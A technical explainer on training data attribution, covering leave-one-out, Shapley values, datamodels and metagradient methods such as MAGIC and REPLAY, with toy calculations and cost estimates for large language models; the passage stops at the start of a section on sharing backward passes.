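# Why Tracing a Model's Behaviour Through Its Whole Training Run Is Intractable, and the Approximations Used Instead

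## What data attribution asks

Data attribution is the study of how a trained model's behaviour depends on particular items in its training data. An item can be a labelled photograph, a sentence or a web page. The behaviour can be the misclassification of an image, or the probability that a language model gives to an answer. The causal question is how the model would behave if it had been trained without the item.

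A developer may want to find the documents behind an unwanted behaviour, or the wrong labels in a dataset. A data marketplace may want to pay contributors according to what their data added. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) breaks such questions into the behaviour to explain, the training entities that might explain it, and the measure that connects them. The entities range from single tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) to whole domains of text. Most work focuses on individual items and groups of items.

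### How training works

A neural network computes its output using adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. Large language models have billions of them. Training starts from initial values and changes the parameters step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on an item. For a language model, the loss is usually the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

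The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would cost too much. The training program instead takes a small batch of items, the minibatch, adds up their gradients, and moves the parameters by that sum times a chosen number, the learning rate η. This is stochastic gradient descent (SGD):

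θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on item i, ∇ stands for the gradient, and the sum runs over the minibatch of step t.

The rule that turns gradients into parameter changes is the optimizer. SGD is the simplest one. Adam, a common choice for language models, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g  and  v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

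The constants β₁ and β₂ are a little below 1, so both averages change slowly. Apart from a correction for the first steps, Adam then changes the parameter by −η·m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An item's gradient therefore keeps affecting the parameters through m and v after the item's own step. For this reason, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) treats the parameters and the two averages as a single optimizer state.

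A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one moment of training, sometimes with the optimizer's averages. The parameters alone are enough to run the model, but continuing an Adam run exactly as it would have gone also requires those averages.

### The question as a function

Give each training item i a data weight wᵢ that multiplies its loss. A weight of 1 keeps the item and a weight of 0 removes it. In the notation of Ilyas and Engstrom, the list of weights w goes into a learning algorithm A, which covers everything else about training: the architecture, the optimizer, the learning rates. Out comes a trained model. A measurement φ reduces that model's behaviour to one number, the query:

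f(w) = φ(A(w))

The actual training run corresponds to f(1), where every weight is 1. For linear regression, f has a closed form, but for a deep network, the direct way to find f(w) at another w is to train again.

The query is usually the loss on a chosen text or image, though it can be any number that varies smoothly with the parameters. Some behaviours, such as a tone that only a reader can recognise, have no obvious formula. For these, *Bergson*, a software library for attribution (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), has a language model grade several outputs and builds a differentiable loss from the grades.

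The removal effect of a set of items S is the change in the query when training runs without them:

Δ(S) = f(1 with the weights of S set to 0) − f(1)

If the query is a loss, a positive Δ means the model does worse without S, so S helped. When S holds a single item, Δ is the *leave-one-out* effect, the oldest measure in the field. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) traces it to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who wrote of "case deletion diagnostics" in 1982.

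Papers differ in the sign they give influence scores, so anyone comparing published scores should check the sign conventions first. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, define influence by giving an item slightly more weight, which makes a helpful item's score negative. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, subtract in opposite orders for ordinary leave-one-out and for their own variant of it.

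The definition also does not specify what stays the same between the two runs. The initial parameters and the order of the data are random, so two runs on identical data produce different models. One can fix these random choices and ask about one particular model, as Ilyas and Engstrom do, or let them vary and ask about the average over many runs, which *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) compares to the average treatment effect in a medical trial. A single item's average effect is hard to measure because it is small compared with the variation between runs. Exact answers to the first question for many individual runs would also answer the second, but knowing the average does not determine what would have happened to a particular model.

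Deleting an item could also shift every later item forward by one place, which would change far more than whether the item is present. *LoRIF* (2026) avoids this by removing the item from its own minibatch, which shrinks from eight items to seven, and leaving all other batches unchanged. Setting the item's data weight to 0 means the same thing.

### A run of two steps

A model with one parameter is small enough to check by hand. Its parameter θ starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. Item a has loss (θ − 1)²/2 and item b has loss (θ − 3)²/2, so a step on a moves θ towards 1 and a step on b moves it towards 3. Training takes one step on a and then one on b. The query is (θ − 2)²/2, which is lowest at θ = 2.

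At θ = 0 the gradient of a's loss is −1, and the first step takes θ to 0.5. There the gradient of b's loss is −2.5, and the second step takes θ to 1.75. The query is then 0.031. Without the step on a, the gradient of b's loss is taken at θ = 0, where it is −3, so training ends at θ = 1.5 and the query is 0.125. The true removal effect of a is therefore +0.094, which means a helped.

| Steps taken | Final θ | Query | Removal effect |
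|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 1.75 | 0.031 | – |
| b only (a removed) | 1.5 | 0.125 | +0.094 |
| a only (b removed) | 0.5 | 1.125 | +1.094 |
| none (both removed) | 0 | 2 | +1.969 |

The step on a moved θ by 0.5, but removing it changes the final θ by only 0.25. Without it, the step on b starts from further away, so it is longer and makes up the other 0.25. An item's effect on the finished model is hard to trace because it depends on all the training that came after.

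Order matters for the same reason. If training takes b first and a second, it ends at θ = 1.25 with a query of 0.281, and removing a lowers the query to 0.125. The same item with the same loss now has a removal effect of −0.156, which means it did harm. Wang and colleagues include this dependence in their definition by removing an item from the specific step that used it, so two identical copies of a document can have different effects. This matters in practice because large language models often pass through their data only once, so each document is used at a single step.

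### Groups, and the assumption that effects add up

Most practical questions concern many items at once: everything from one publisher, say, or every document on a certain topic. A dataset of n items has 2ⁿ possible subsets, far too many to score one by one. Nearly all methods therefore produce one score per item and estimate a group's effect as the sum of its members' scores. This is the additivity assumption:

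Δ(S) ≈ Σ Δ({i}), summed over the items i in S

In the two-step run it fails badly. The separate effects of a and b add up to 1.188, while removing both raises the query by 1.969. Writing out the final parameter as a function of the weights shows two reasons:

θ = 0.5wₐ + 1.5w_b − 0.25wₐw_b

The last term multiplies the two weights, so each item's contribution depends on whether the other is present. The query is also nonlinear, since it squares the distance from 2.

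Near-duplicate documents are a common example. If only one is removed, the model can still learn the same thing from the other, so each leave-one-out effect is small. Removing both may have a large effect, which the sum of the two small effects understates. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that the sum overstates the benefit of adding both documents to a set that has neither, because adding both does about as much as adding one. They also proved that for logistic regression, a simple classifier, two similar items overlap when their labels agree and complement each other when their labels differ.

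*STRIDE* (2026) states additivity as a formal assumption and observes that methods based on gradients or on a model's internal representations rely on it implicitly. Many of these methods do so because they use a first-order estimate, which replaces f near w = 1 with a linear function, so effects add up exactly. Heo and colleagues stress that this is a property of the estimate, not of retraining. Additive scores remain the norm, but some methods drop the assumption. Heo and colleagues add a term for each pair of items, and *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) fits a compact model of joint effects to the results of many training runs.

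These errors matter less than the toy example suggests if one only needs to rank groups by their effect. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) compared summed scores with the results of retraining on real datasets. The sums correlated well with the true effects even where the errors in size were large. Their theory doesn't guarantee this correlation in general, so it seems to depend partly on the datasets.

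### The linear datamodeling score

The standard measure of accuracy builds on this distinction between order and size. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced it as the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. Choose m random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, and write each as a list of weights w⁽ʲ⁾ made up of ones and zeros. Retrain on each subset and record the true query. Then predict the same values from the scores alone. If τᵢ is the estimated removal effect of item i, the prediction is

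f̂(w) = f(1) + Σ (1 − wᵢ)τᵢ

that is, the original query plus the scores of all the missing items. The LDS is the Spearman correlation ρ between the two lists, meaning the ordinary correlation after ranks have replaced the values:

LDS = ρ( f(w⁽¹⁾), …, f(w⁽ᵐ⁾) ; f̂(w⁽¹⁾), …, f̂(w⁽ᵐ⁾) )

A score of 1 means the predictions rank all the retrained models correctly, and a score of 0 is what chance would give. Researchers usually report the average score over many queries. The retraining takes hundreds of runs.

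The LDS depends only on ranks, so multiplying every score by ten leaves it unchanged. In the two-step run, using the true leave-one-out effects as scores gives predictions of 0.125, 1.125 and 1.219 for the three reduced runs in the table, against true values of 0.125, 1.125 and 2. (A real test would use subsets of equal size.) The last prediction is off by 0.78, but the order is right, so the rank correlation is 1. A high LDS therefore supports claims about which removals matter more, but not, by itself, claims about how far the loss would move.

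### Resemblance is a different question

Much of the work called attribution looks for training text that resembles an output. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds the data that led the model to produce it.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built a system of the first sort, *OLMoTrace*. It finds long word-for-word matches between a language model's answer and 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, and returns the matching documents in about four and a half seconds. The researchers warn users not to read the matches as causes of the answer. The model might have written the same words without any one of those documents, and documents that share no phrase with the answer may have shaped it.

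*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) reports a Google DeepMind experiment that looked for the passages behind the factual answers of a model with 8 billion parameters. It compared the paper's gradient-based method, TrackStar, with BM25, a classical search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a prompt. BM25 placed a passage stating the fact among its first ten results for 84.5% of facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. The researchers then gave the finished model one extra training step on each retrieved passage. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11% on average, and BM25's by 0.83%. Because this test adds a passage at the end of training instead of removing it from the middle, it is only indirect evidence about the effects of removal. Still, the set of passages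 that state a fact clearly differs from the set that change the model's predictions. For a prompt about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, TrackStar's first result was about a Californian professor also called Alemayehu. A model that has learned nothing about Shumye may well predict Addis Ababa from his name.

Poor retrieval can also mean that the method has simply failed. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented facts, so that the documents stating a fact were its only possible source. With one document per fact, the TRAK method of Park and colleagues recovered about 90% of the right documents. With fifty per fact it recovered under 10%, and when the experimenters added irrelevant texts in the format of the test question, it recovered almost none. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names of the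 invented functions. The results with fifty documents are harder to interpret because removing any one of them probably changes little, while removing the whole group has a large effect. A test that counts source documents and a test that measures leave-one-out effects can therefore disagree even if both are correct.

### Four ways to an answer

Retraining without the items gives the removal effect by definition, but each set of items requires a new run. The other approaches work from the original run and differ in how much of it they keep.

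Differentiating through the whole run finds how f changes as the weights move slightly away from 1. It requires every state that training passed through, whether saved or recomputed. In the two-step run, those states are 0, 0.5 and 1.75. Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC works this way.

A less demanding approach is to keep a few checkpoints and make an assumption about the training between them. SOURCE, one of the methods in Quirke and colleagues' library, divides training into segments and treats the gradients and the curvature of the loss as constant within each.

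The last option is to keep only the finished model, θ = 1.75 in the example, and infer the effect of earlier steps from the shape of the loss around that point. Outsiders often have no other choice for a model's original training because, as Quirke and colleagues note, only the final checkpoint is accessible for open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen.

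## Why retraining cannot give the answer

Retraining is the best method for answering one question about a small model, because it directly measures the effect of removing training data. But computing leave-one-out scores for every item in a dataset of n items takes n further training runs.

### The bill for a billion documents

The technical report *EngGPT2* (2026) states that training one language model took about 250,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs), or €500,000 at €2 an hour. If the training data held a billion documents, computing leave-one-out scores for all of them, with one retraining per document, would take 2.5 × 10¹⁴ GPU-hours and cost €500 trillion. A million GPUs would need about 28,500 years. Even if computing became a thousand times cheaper, the scores would cost €500 billion.

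Leading models take far more computation per run. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, and the model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. One run therefore takes roughly 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations, about 170 times the EngGPT2 total. At the same speed per chip, the million GPUs would need nearly five million years. A billion documents is probably too low a guess here as well, since the average document would then be 33,000 tokens long.

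If training uses each document only once, the runs with and without a given document are identical until the step that uses it, so a developer who had saved every state could restart from there. On average this would halve the computation. Removing documents in groups saves much more, since comparing a thousand publishers takes only a thousand runs. But someone has to choose the groups in advance, and the result doesn't show which documents within a group mattered.

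### Shapley values

Leave-one-out can also give the wrong kind of answer, as it does for near-duplicate documents, which both score low even if the model depends on having one of them. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed using the Shapley value instead, a rule from game theory for dividing a reward among players who earned it together. Let V(S) be the performance of a model trained on the set S. The value of item i is

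φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / (n−1 choose |S|), summed over all sets S that leave out i

The formula averages the change in performance from adding the item to each possible set of the other items, first over sets of the same size and then over the sizes. Ghorbani and Zou showed that, up to a constant factor, only this formula meets three conditions: an item that never changes performance gets zero, two interchangeable items get the same value, and an item's values for separate test questions add up to its value for all of them together.

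The two-step run from the previous section has four possible training sets, so its Shapley values are easy to compute. Let V be minus the query, since a lower loss is better. Item a improves the query by 0.875 when it is alone and by 0.094 when b is present, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.48. Item b improves the query by 1.875 alone and by 1.094 when a is present, so its Shapley value is 1.48. The two values sum to 1.97, the full effect of removing both items, whereas the leave-one-out effects summed to only 1.19.

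Ghorbani and Zou also tested Shapley values and leave-one-out as ways to find wrongly labelled items in three datasets, inspecting the lowest-valued items first. Shapley values exposed the errors early in all three. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for logistic regression, but for the other two models it was about as good as random inspection.

Computing Shapley values exactly takes a training run for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n training items, or about 10¹⁵ runs for fifty items. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the values by sampling. They put the items in a random order, add them one at a time, retrain after each addition, and record how much performance improves. Once performance is close to that of a model trained on the full dataset, they stop and count the remaining items as adding nothing.

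*Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) gives a number of random orders that is enough to bring one item's estimate within ε of the truth with probability 1 − δ:

m ≥ r² log(2/δ) / 2ε²

Here r is the range of the item's possible contributions. With r = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 18,400 orders. Each order needs one run with the item and one without, so a single item takes nearly 37,000 runs. Even that precision is too coarse to be useful for a large corpus. The values of all the items add up to the total gain from training, so if that gain is at most 1, a billion documents have an average value of at most one billionth.

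### Datamodels: learning from many runs

A leave-one-out run tells the experimenter about one item. A run on a random half of the data carries some information about all of them. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, used this fact to turn attribution into a regression problem. They trained many models on random subsets and then fitted a linear function that predicts the query from the list of items present:

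g(w) = c₀ + Σ cᵢwᵢ

Here wᵢ is item i's data weight, 1 or 0, and the coefficient cᵢ is that item's score. The fit minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the sizes of the coefficients. The penalty pushes most coefficients to zero. Without it, a fit to 300,000 models predicted new results worse than a fit to 10,000 with a well-chosen penalty.

The main test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the data. They trained another 1.5 million on 10% subsets, 750,000 on 20% subsets and 600,000 on 75% subsets. For a second dataset, with 21,404 training images, they trained between 150,000 and 375,000 models for each subset size. This was feasible because a CIFAR-10 model trained on half the data takes 17 seconds on one GPU, and a machine with eight GPUs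 can train 40,000 a day. The researchers could also use the same models to fit a separate datamodel for each test image, without training more classifiers.

The datamodels accurately predicted the margin, which is the model's score for the right class minus its highest score for a wrong one. On new random subsets, the predicted margins correlated above 0.99 with the average margins of 100 retrained models. The datamodels also predicted the effects of deliberately chosen removals, with rank correlations of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on the second dataset. For about half of a sample of 300 test images, removing a chosen set of 250 or fewer training images was estimated to be enough to make the average model misclassify the test image.

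So a simple additive function can describe the results of training a deep network very well, at least for these classifiers. But fitting that function doesn't take fewer runs than leave-one-out. The 300,000 models amount to six per training image. If that ratio held, a billion documents would require six billion runs.

### Why no formula shortens the work

Linear regression does not require retraining because its loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the loss's graph never runs below the graph. When a convex loss has a single lowest point, training that runs to completion ends there whatever route it takes. The final model then depends only on the data and the weight given to each example, and we can use calculus to find how the lowest point moves when a weight changes.

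The loss of a deep network isn't convex. It has many low points, and the one that training reaches depends on the starting values and on every training step. Ilyas and Engstrom note that the derivative then has no closed form, so one has to follow the steps instead.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write this out for SGD. Let rₜ be the rate at which the parameters at step t change as the weight of one item falls below 1. With the minibatch sums used earlier, the chain rule gives

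rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηₜHₜ) rₜ + ηₜgₜ

The vector gₜ is the item's gradient if the item is in that step's minibatch, and zero otherwise. The matrix Hₜ is the Hessian of the minibatch loss. It contains the loss's second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as the parameters change. The matrix I is the identity, which leaves a vector unchanged.

In the two-step run, a's gradient is −1 and the learning rate is 0.5, so r is −0.5 after the first step. The loss on b has a second derivative of 1, so the second step multiplies r by 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, giving −0.25. This is exactly the change in the final θ when a is missing. When the curvature is negative, as it can be in a deep network, the factor is greater than 1 and the step enlarges the effect.

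Every later step applies such a factor. DeepSeek's larger model used at most 94.4 million tokens per step, so its 33 trillion tokens took at least 350,000 steps. The effect of a document from the first day passes through nearly all of them, and each step's factor depends on the other documents in its minibatch and on the parameters at that moment. (DeepSeek mostly used an optimizer other than SGD, which makes the factors more complicated.)

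Removing an item entirely is even harder to handle, because the recursion describes only the effect of a very small reduction in the item's weight. Full removal shifts the later parameters further, which also changes the later gradients and Hessians. The toy example avoids this problem only because its losses have constant curvature. No part of the final parameters belongs to a single document, so a document's contribution cannot be subtracted from them.

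### Retraining is noisy

A budget large enough for one run per item would still not settle the matter, because results vary from run to run even on the same data. Ilyas and Engstrom separate the consequences for a prediction f̂(w) of the query f(w). With E for the average over runs,

E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²]

The first term on the right is the *reducible error*, the squared distance between the prediction and the average result. A better method can bring it to zero. The second is the *irreducible error*, the variance of the results. It is the same for every attribution method because it comes from starting values and data order, not from which items are present.

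Suppose the query averages 2.00 over many training runs with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a method predicts 2.03. The reducible error is 0.03² = 0.0009 and the irreducible error is 0.10² = 0.01. A method that predicted the average exactly would remove only about 8% of the total error.

The same noise affects a direct measurement of the removal effect. Call the standard deviation between runs σ and the true average effect δ. An experimenter trains k models with the item and k without it, all with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices), and compares the two averages. The standard error of the difference is σ√(2/k). By the usual convention, a test should raise a false alarm 5% of the time and catch a real effect 80% of the time. For that, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

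k ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

Detecting an effect one tenth the size of the spread therefore takes about 1,570 seeds on each side, or 3,140 runs. At the EngGPT2 price of about €500,000 per run, testing one document would cost €1.57 billion. Testing another would require 1,570 new models trained without that document, though the models trained on the full data could be reused.

| Size of the effect | Runs with the item | Runs without it |
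|---|---|---|
| Equal to the spread | 16 | 16 |
| One tenth | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| One hundredth | 157,000 | 157,000 |
| One thousandth | 15.7 million | 15.7 million |

Using the same seed for both runs in a pair can reduce the number of pairs needed, to a tenth if the paired results have a correlation of 0.9. The correlation depends on whether a small change early in training stays small.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues saw this noise in an experiment with a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. They trained it with 500 seeds, removed four training examples one at a time, and retrained with every seed. They compared the results with predictions from differentiating through training. The correlation was close to zero across individual runs but approached 90% between averages over hundreds of seeds. Earlier researchers had taken near-zero correlations as evidence that attribution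 methods fail at leave-one-out, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe as "not broken, just noisy". An experiment with four examples and a tiny network can't show that noise explains every earlier failure, but it does show that a method can predict the average effect well and still appear to fail when tested on single runs.

### This model or a typical one

How the noise matters depends on whether the question is about one particular model or the average run. Someone investigating why a deployed chatbot gave a dangerous answer needs to know about that chatbot. A developer choosing data for the next model needs the typical effect, because the next run will have its own random choices. A data marketplace probably does too, since otherwise a contributor's payment would depend partly on the random choices in one run.

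For the particular model, fixing the random choices makes the query an exact function of the data weights, so the irreducible error in Ilyas and Engstrom's formula is zero. One retraining with the same choices gives the answer, if the training program can reproduce a run exactly.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that training can be chaotic, so even with everything else fixed, a small change in the data may lead to completely different parameters. A method that considers only small shifts around the original model would then fail to predict the result of retraining, though actually retraining would still give the right answer. The objection also doesn't apply to every run. Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC predicts single-run results almost perfectly when training responds smoothly to the weights on the training examples.

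Mlodozeniec and colleagues provide some direct evidence on the developer's question. They used influence functions, which take less compute than retraining, to choose 5,000 harmful images to delete from CIFAR-10. Deleting the images that looked harmful on average over ten seeds improved accuracy more than choosing a separate set for each seed. Part of the gain may come from averaging out errors in the influence scores, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of asking about the average over seeds instead of each seed separately.

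Averaging over runs can also hide a data point's effect on how much the runs differ. In a small regression example from the same paper, removing one point changed the average prediction only modestly but made the results of different runs far more spread out. A developer who cares about reliability would want to know about that point, but it would rank low by average removal effect.

### What a rerun would need

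Outsiders usually can't repeat a training run, however much they spend. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what determines a trained model: the code, the data, settings such as the learning rate, the random numbers drawn, the software versions and the hardware. The random numbers depend on how work is scheduled across machines as well as on the seed. Hatta argues that even publishing every component doesn't guarantee that others can rebuild identical parameters. Without the data order and the intermediate checkpoints, outsiders also can't restart a run halfway.

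Modern training has several stages, which complicates the question that retraining is meant to answer. After the main training on text, DeepSeek made separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding. Each specialist learned from examples and then from rewards for its own outputs. A final model then learned to imitate the specialists. A document from the first stage can affect all of these models. Removing it would also change the text that the models write and learn from in later stages. A full rerun would have to generate that text again, because reusing the old outputs would leave out this part of the document's effect.

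The training procedure can also change depending on what happens during the run. *DeepSeek-V4* describes an automatic system that detects sudden jumps in the loss, rolls training back a short way, and continues for a while with a modified training method. If removing a document caused or prevented such a jump, the original run and the retraining run would follow different procedures from then on.

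Finally, computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the sum. In the common 32-bit format, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. GPUs add gradients in parallel, often in whatever order the parts arrive, so two runs with the same seed can produce different models. A difference between the original model and a rerun without some document may therefore be due to rounding alone.

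Engineers who control the whole system can make training repeatable. DeepSeek rewrote its GPU programs to add numbers in a set order, and reports little loss of speed. PyTorch, a widely used training library, has a deterministic mode, but it guarantees identical results only within one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). A developer who wants to rerun an old model exactly may therefore have to keep the old software and hardware along with the data.

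## Differentiating through the whole training run

Retraining measures the effect of one removal at a time. Unrolling treats the original run as one long computation and differentiates the query through it. The result, called a metagradient, contains one derivative for each data weight, so a single calculation scores every item in the dataset.

### The chain rule, run backwards

The recursion for r in the previous section runs forwards, tracking one document's effect from step to step in a vector with one entry per parameter. A billion documents would need a billion such vectors. If we instead apply the chain rule backwards from the query, one vector is enough for all the documents.

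Let sₜ be the optimizer state after t steps, and let hₜ be the update that produces the next state:

sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, w)

After T steps the query is f(w) = φ(s_T). A change in the data weights w alters the result of each update directly, and each alteration then passes through all the later updates. Adding up these contributions gives

∂f/∂w = Σ uₜ₊₁ · ∂hₜ/∂w, summed over t = 0, …, T − 1

Here uₜ = ∂f/∂sₜ is the sensitivity of the query to the state at step t. It describes how the query would change if that state shifted slightly and training then continued as before. Each sensitivity follows from the next one:

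uₜ = uₜ₊₁ · ∂hₜ/∂sₜ

The backward pass therefore goes as follows:

1. Compute u_T, the gradient of the query at the final state.
2. Load the state and the minibatch from the start of the last step.
3. For each item in the minibatch, multiply u_T by the effect of the item's weight on the update. This is the item's contribution from that step.
4. Use the second formula to move u back by one step.
5. Repeat for every earlier step, and add up each item's contributions.

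For SGD, an item in the minibatch of step t contributes −ηₜ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ) · uₜ₊₁, and the sensitivity becomes uₜ = (I − ηₜHₜ)uₜ₊₁. With Adam, u also has entries for the two running averages.

The Hessian Hₜ of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store, so the software computes the product of Hₜ and u without forming the matrix, by differentiating the gradient. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) estimate that this "backwards pass over a backwards pass" takes two to three times as much computation as an ordinary backwards pass.

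### The two-step run again

In the two-step run, training ends at θ = 1.75, where the slope of the query (θ − 2)²/2 is u₂ = −0.25. The last step used b, whose gradient was −2.5, so the derivative with respect to b's weight is −0.5 × (−2.5) × (−0.25) = −0.3125. The curvature of b's loss is 1, so moving back one step gives u₁ = (1 − 0.5) × (−0.25) = −0.125. The first step used a, whose gradient was −1, so the derivative with respect to a's weight is −0.5 × (−1) × (−0.125) = −0.0625.

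Removing an item lowers its weight by 1, so the predicted removal effect is minus the derivative.

| Item removed | Predicted effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| a | +0.0625 | +0.094 |
| b | +0.3125 | +1.094 |

The predictions put a and b in the right order, but both are too small. The error comes from replacing the curved query with its tangent line at θ = 1.75, not from following the training steps, since removing a shifts the final θ by exactly the −0.25 that the forward recursion gave. For a, the tangent line gives 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 and leaves out the squared term, 0.25²/2 = 0.031. For b, the shift is 1.25 and the missing term is 0.78.

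When researchers call this method exact, they mean that it computes the derivative exactly. The removal effect is still an estimate, and in a deep network the final parameters respond nonlinearly to the data weights, which adds to the error.

### Storing the states or computing them again

Software normally computes derivatives by automatic differentiation, which records the intermediate results of a calculation and then works backward through them using the chain rule. Doing this directly for a training run means recording the results of every operation in it. Engstrom and colleagues note that this would take terabytes even for a toy network trained on handwritten digits.

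A less wasteful method saves only the optimizer state after each step and recomputes the operations within a step when the backward pass reaches it. For a model with a billion parameters trained with Adam, each state contains the parameters and Adam's two running averages for each one, which makes three billion numbers. At four bytes per number, that is 12 GB per step, so a run of 100,000 steps would need 1.2 petabytes.

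REPLAY, an algorithm from Engstrom and colleagues, saves far fewer states and repeats parts of training to recover the others. Suppose it divides the 100,000 steps into ten segments and saves the state at the start of each. The backward pass needs the final states first, so the program restarts from step 90,000 and saves a state every 1,000 steps. It then restarts from step 99,000 and saves one every 100 steps, and so on, until it has the last ten states. It differentiates through those ten steps, deletes their states, and recovers the ten before them in the same way.

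With k segments at each level, there are log_k(T) levels, so the program holds about k·log_k(T) states at a time. It repeats the whole run once for each level, which makes 1 + log_k(T) trainings including the original run, not counting the work of differentiation. For k = 10 and T = 100,000 steps, there are five levels, so the program holds about 50 states (600 GB) and does six trainings.

Quirke and colleagues added another method to their Bergson library. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of training steps, and its storage grows with the square root of that number. One way to achieve this is to save every 316th state and then rerun the training one 316-step segment at a time, which means running the training about twice in total.

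| Method | States stored at once | Storage | Trainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save everything | 100,000 | 1.2 PB | 1 |
| REPLAY, k = 2 | about 33 | 400 GB | about 18 |
| REPLAY, k = 10 | 50 | 600 GB | 6 |
| Square-root storage | about 630 | 7.6 TB | about 2 |

A developer can therefore solve the memory problem, at least if they planned ahead. The repeated steps have to reproduce the original states, so the data order and all other random choices must stay fixed, and the rounding differences described earlier can still make the states differ. Running the optimizer in reverse would avoid storing states altogether, but Engstrom and colleagues point out that even plain SGD isn't reversible, and that reversible optimizers lose precision in practice.

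### How well MAGIC predicts retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC uses REPLAY to compute the derivative with respect to each data weight. The negative of that derivative is the item's score in the linear prediction behind the LDS. To test the scores, Ilyas and Engstrom retrained the model without random subsets of the data, keeping the same starting values and data order. One test used ResNet-9, a small image classifier, trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for 600 steps. With 1% of the images removed, the average LDS over 50 test images was 0.96.

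Another test used Gemma-2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned it on roughly 300,000 examples of instructions and answers using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. They then predicted the model's losses on 32 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and the LDS was 0.97. The predictions were also close in value to the true losses, which the LDS doesn't measure.

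Other groups have obtained similar results. When Quirke and colleagues repeated a third experiment by Ilyas and Engstrom, fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, they measured an LDS of 0.983 against 400 retrained models.

Accuracy falls as more data is removed, because the linear prediction holds only near the full dataset. The size of the drop depends on the run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that a ResNet-9 trained for 2,000 steps had an LDS of 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short children's stories, the values were 0.995 and 0.996.

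Each MAGIC query takes about 3 to 5 times as much compute as training the model. On CIFAR-10, this takes 15 minutes on one GPU. At the EngGPT2 price of €500,000 per run, one query would cost €1.5 million to €2.5 million, and probably more, since a long run has to repeat many of its steps. That is a tiny fraction of the €500 trillion it would cost to retrain once without each of a billion documents, but a thousand separate queries would still cost billions.

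Tracing a model's behaviour to its fine-tuning data takes much less compute than tracing it to its pretraining data. Quirke and colleagues applied MAGIC to a 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned with LoRA on 130 million tokens, to find the tokens that had improved its performance on a test of hazardous biological knowledge. They then retrained it without the 10% of tokens that had the highest MAGIC scores. The loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. This confirms that the scores identified tokens that mattered, but it doesn't show how accurately they predicted the size of the change.

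Dass, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *GUILD*, use MAGIC to decide which demonstrations people should record next for a robot. Their query is the loss on a few demonstrations from the setting where the robot will be used, because measuring its success rate would take expensive trials. They recompute the scores after each new batch of recordings, since a type of demonstration becomes less valuable once the dataset already contains many examples of it.

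### Sharing passes among queries

If only the total loss on a test set matters, one backward pass is enough, because the total is a single query. Scoring each test question separately normally takes one pass per question.

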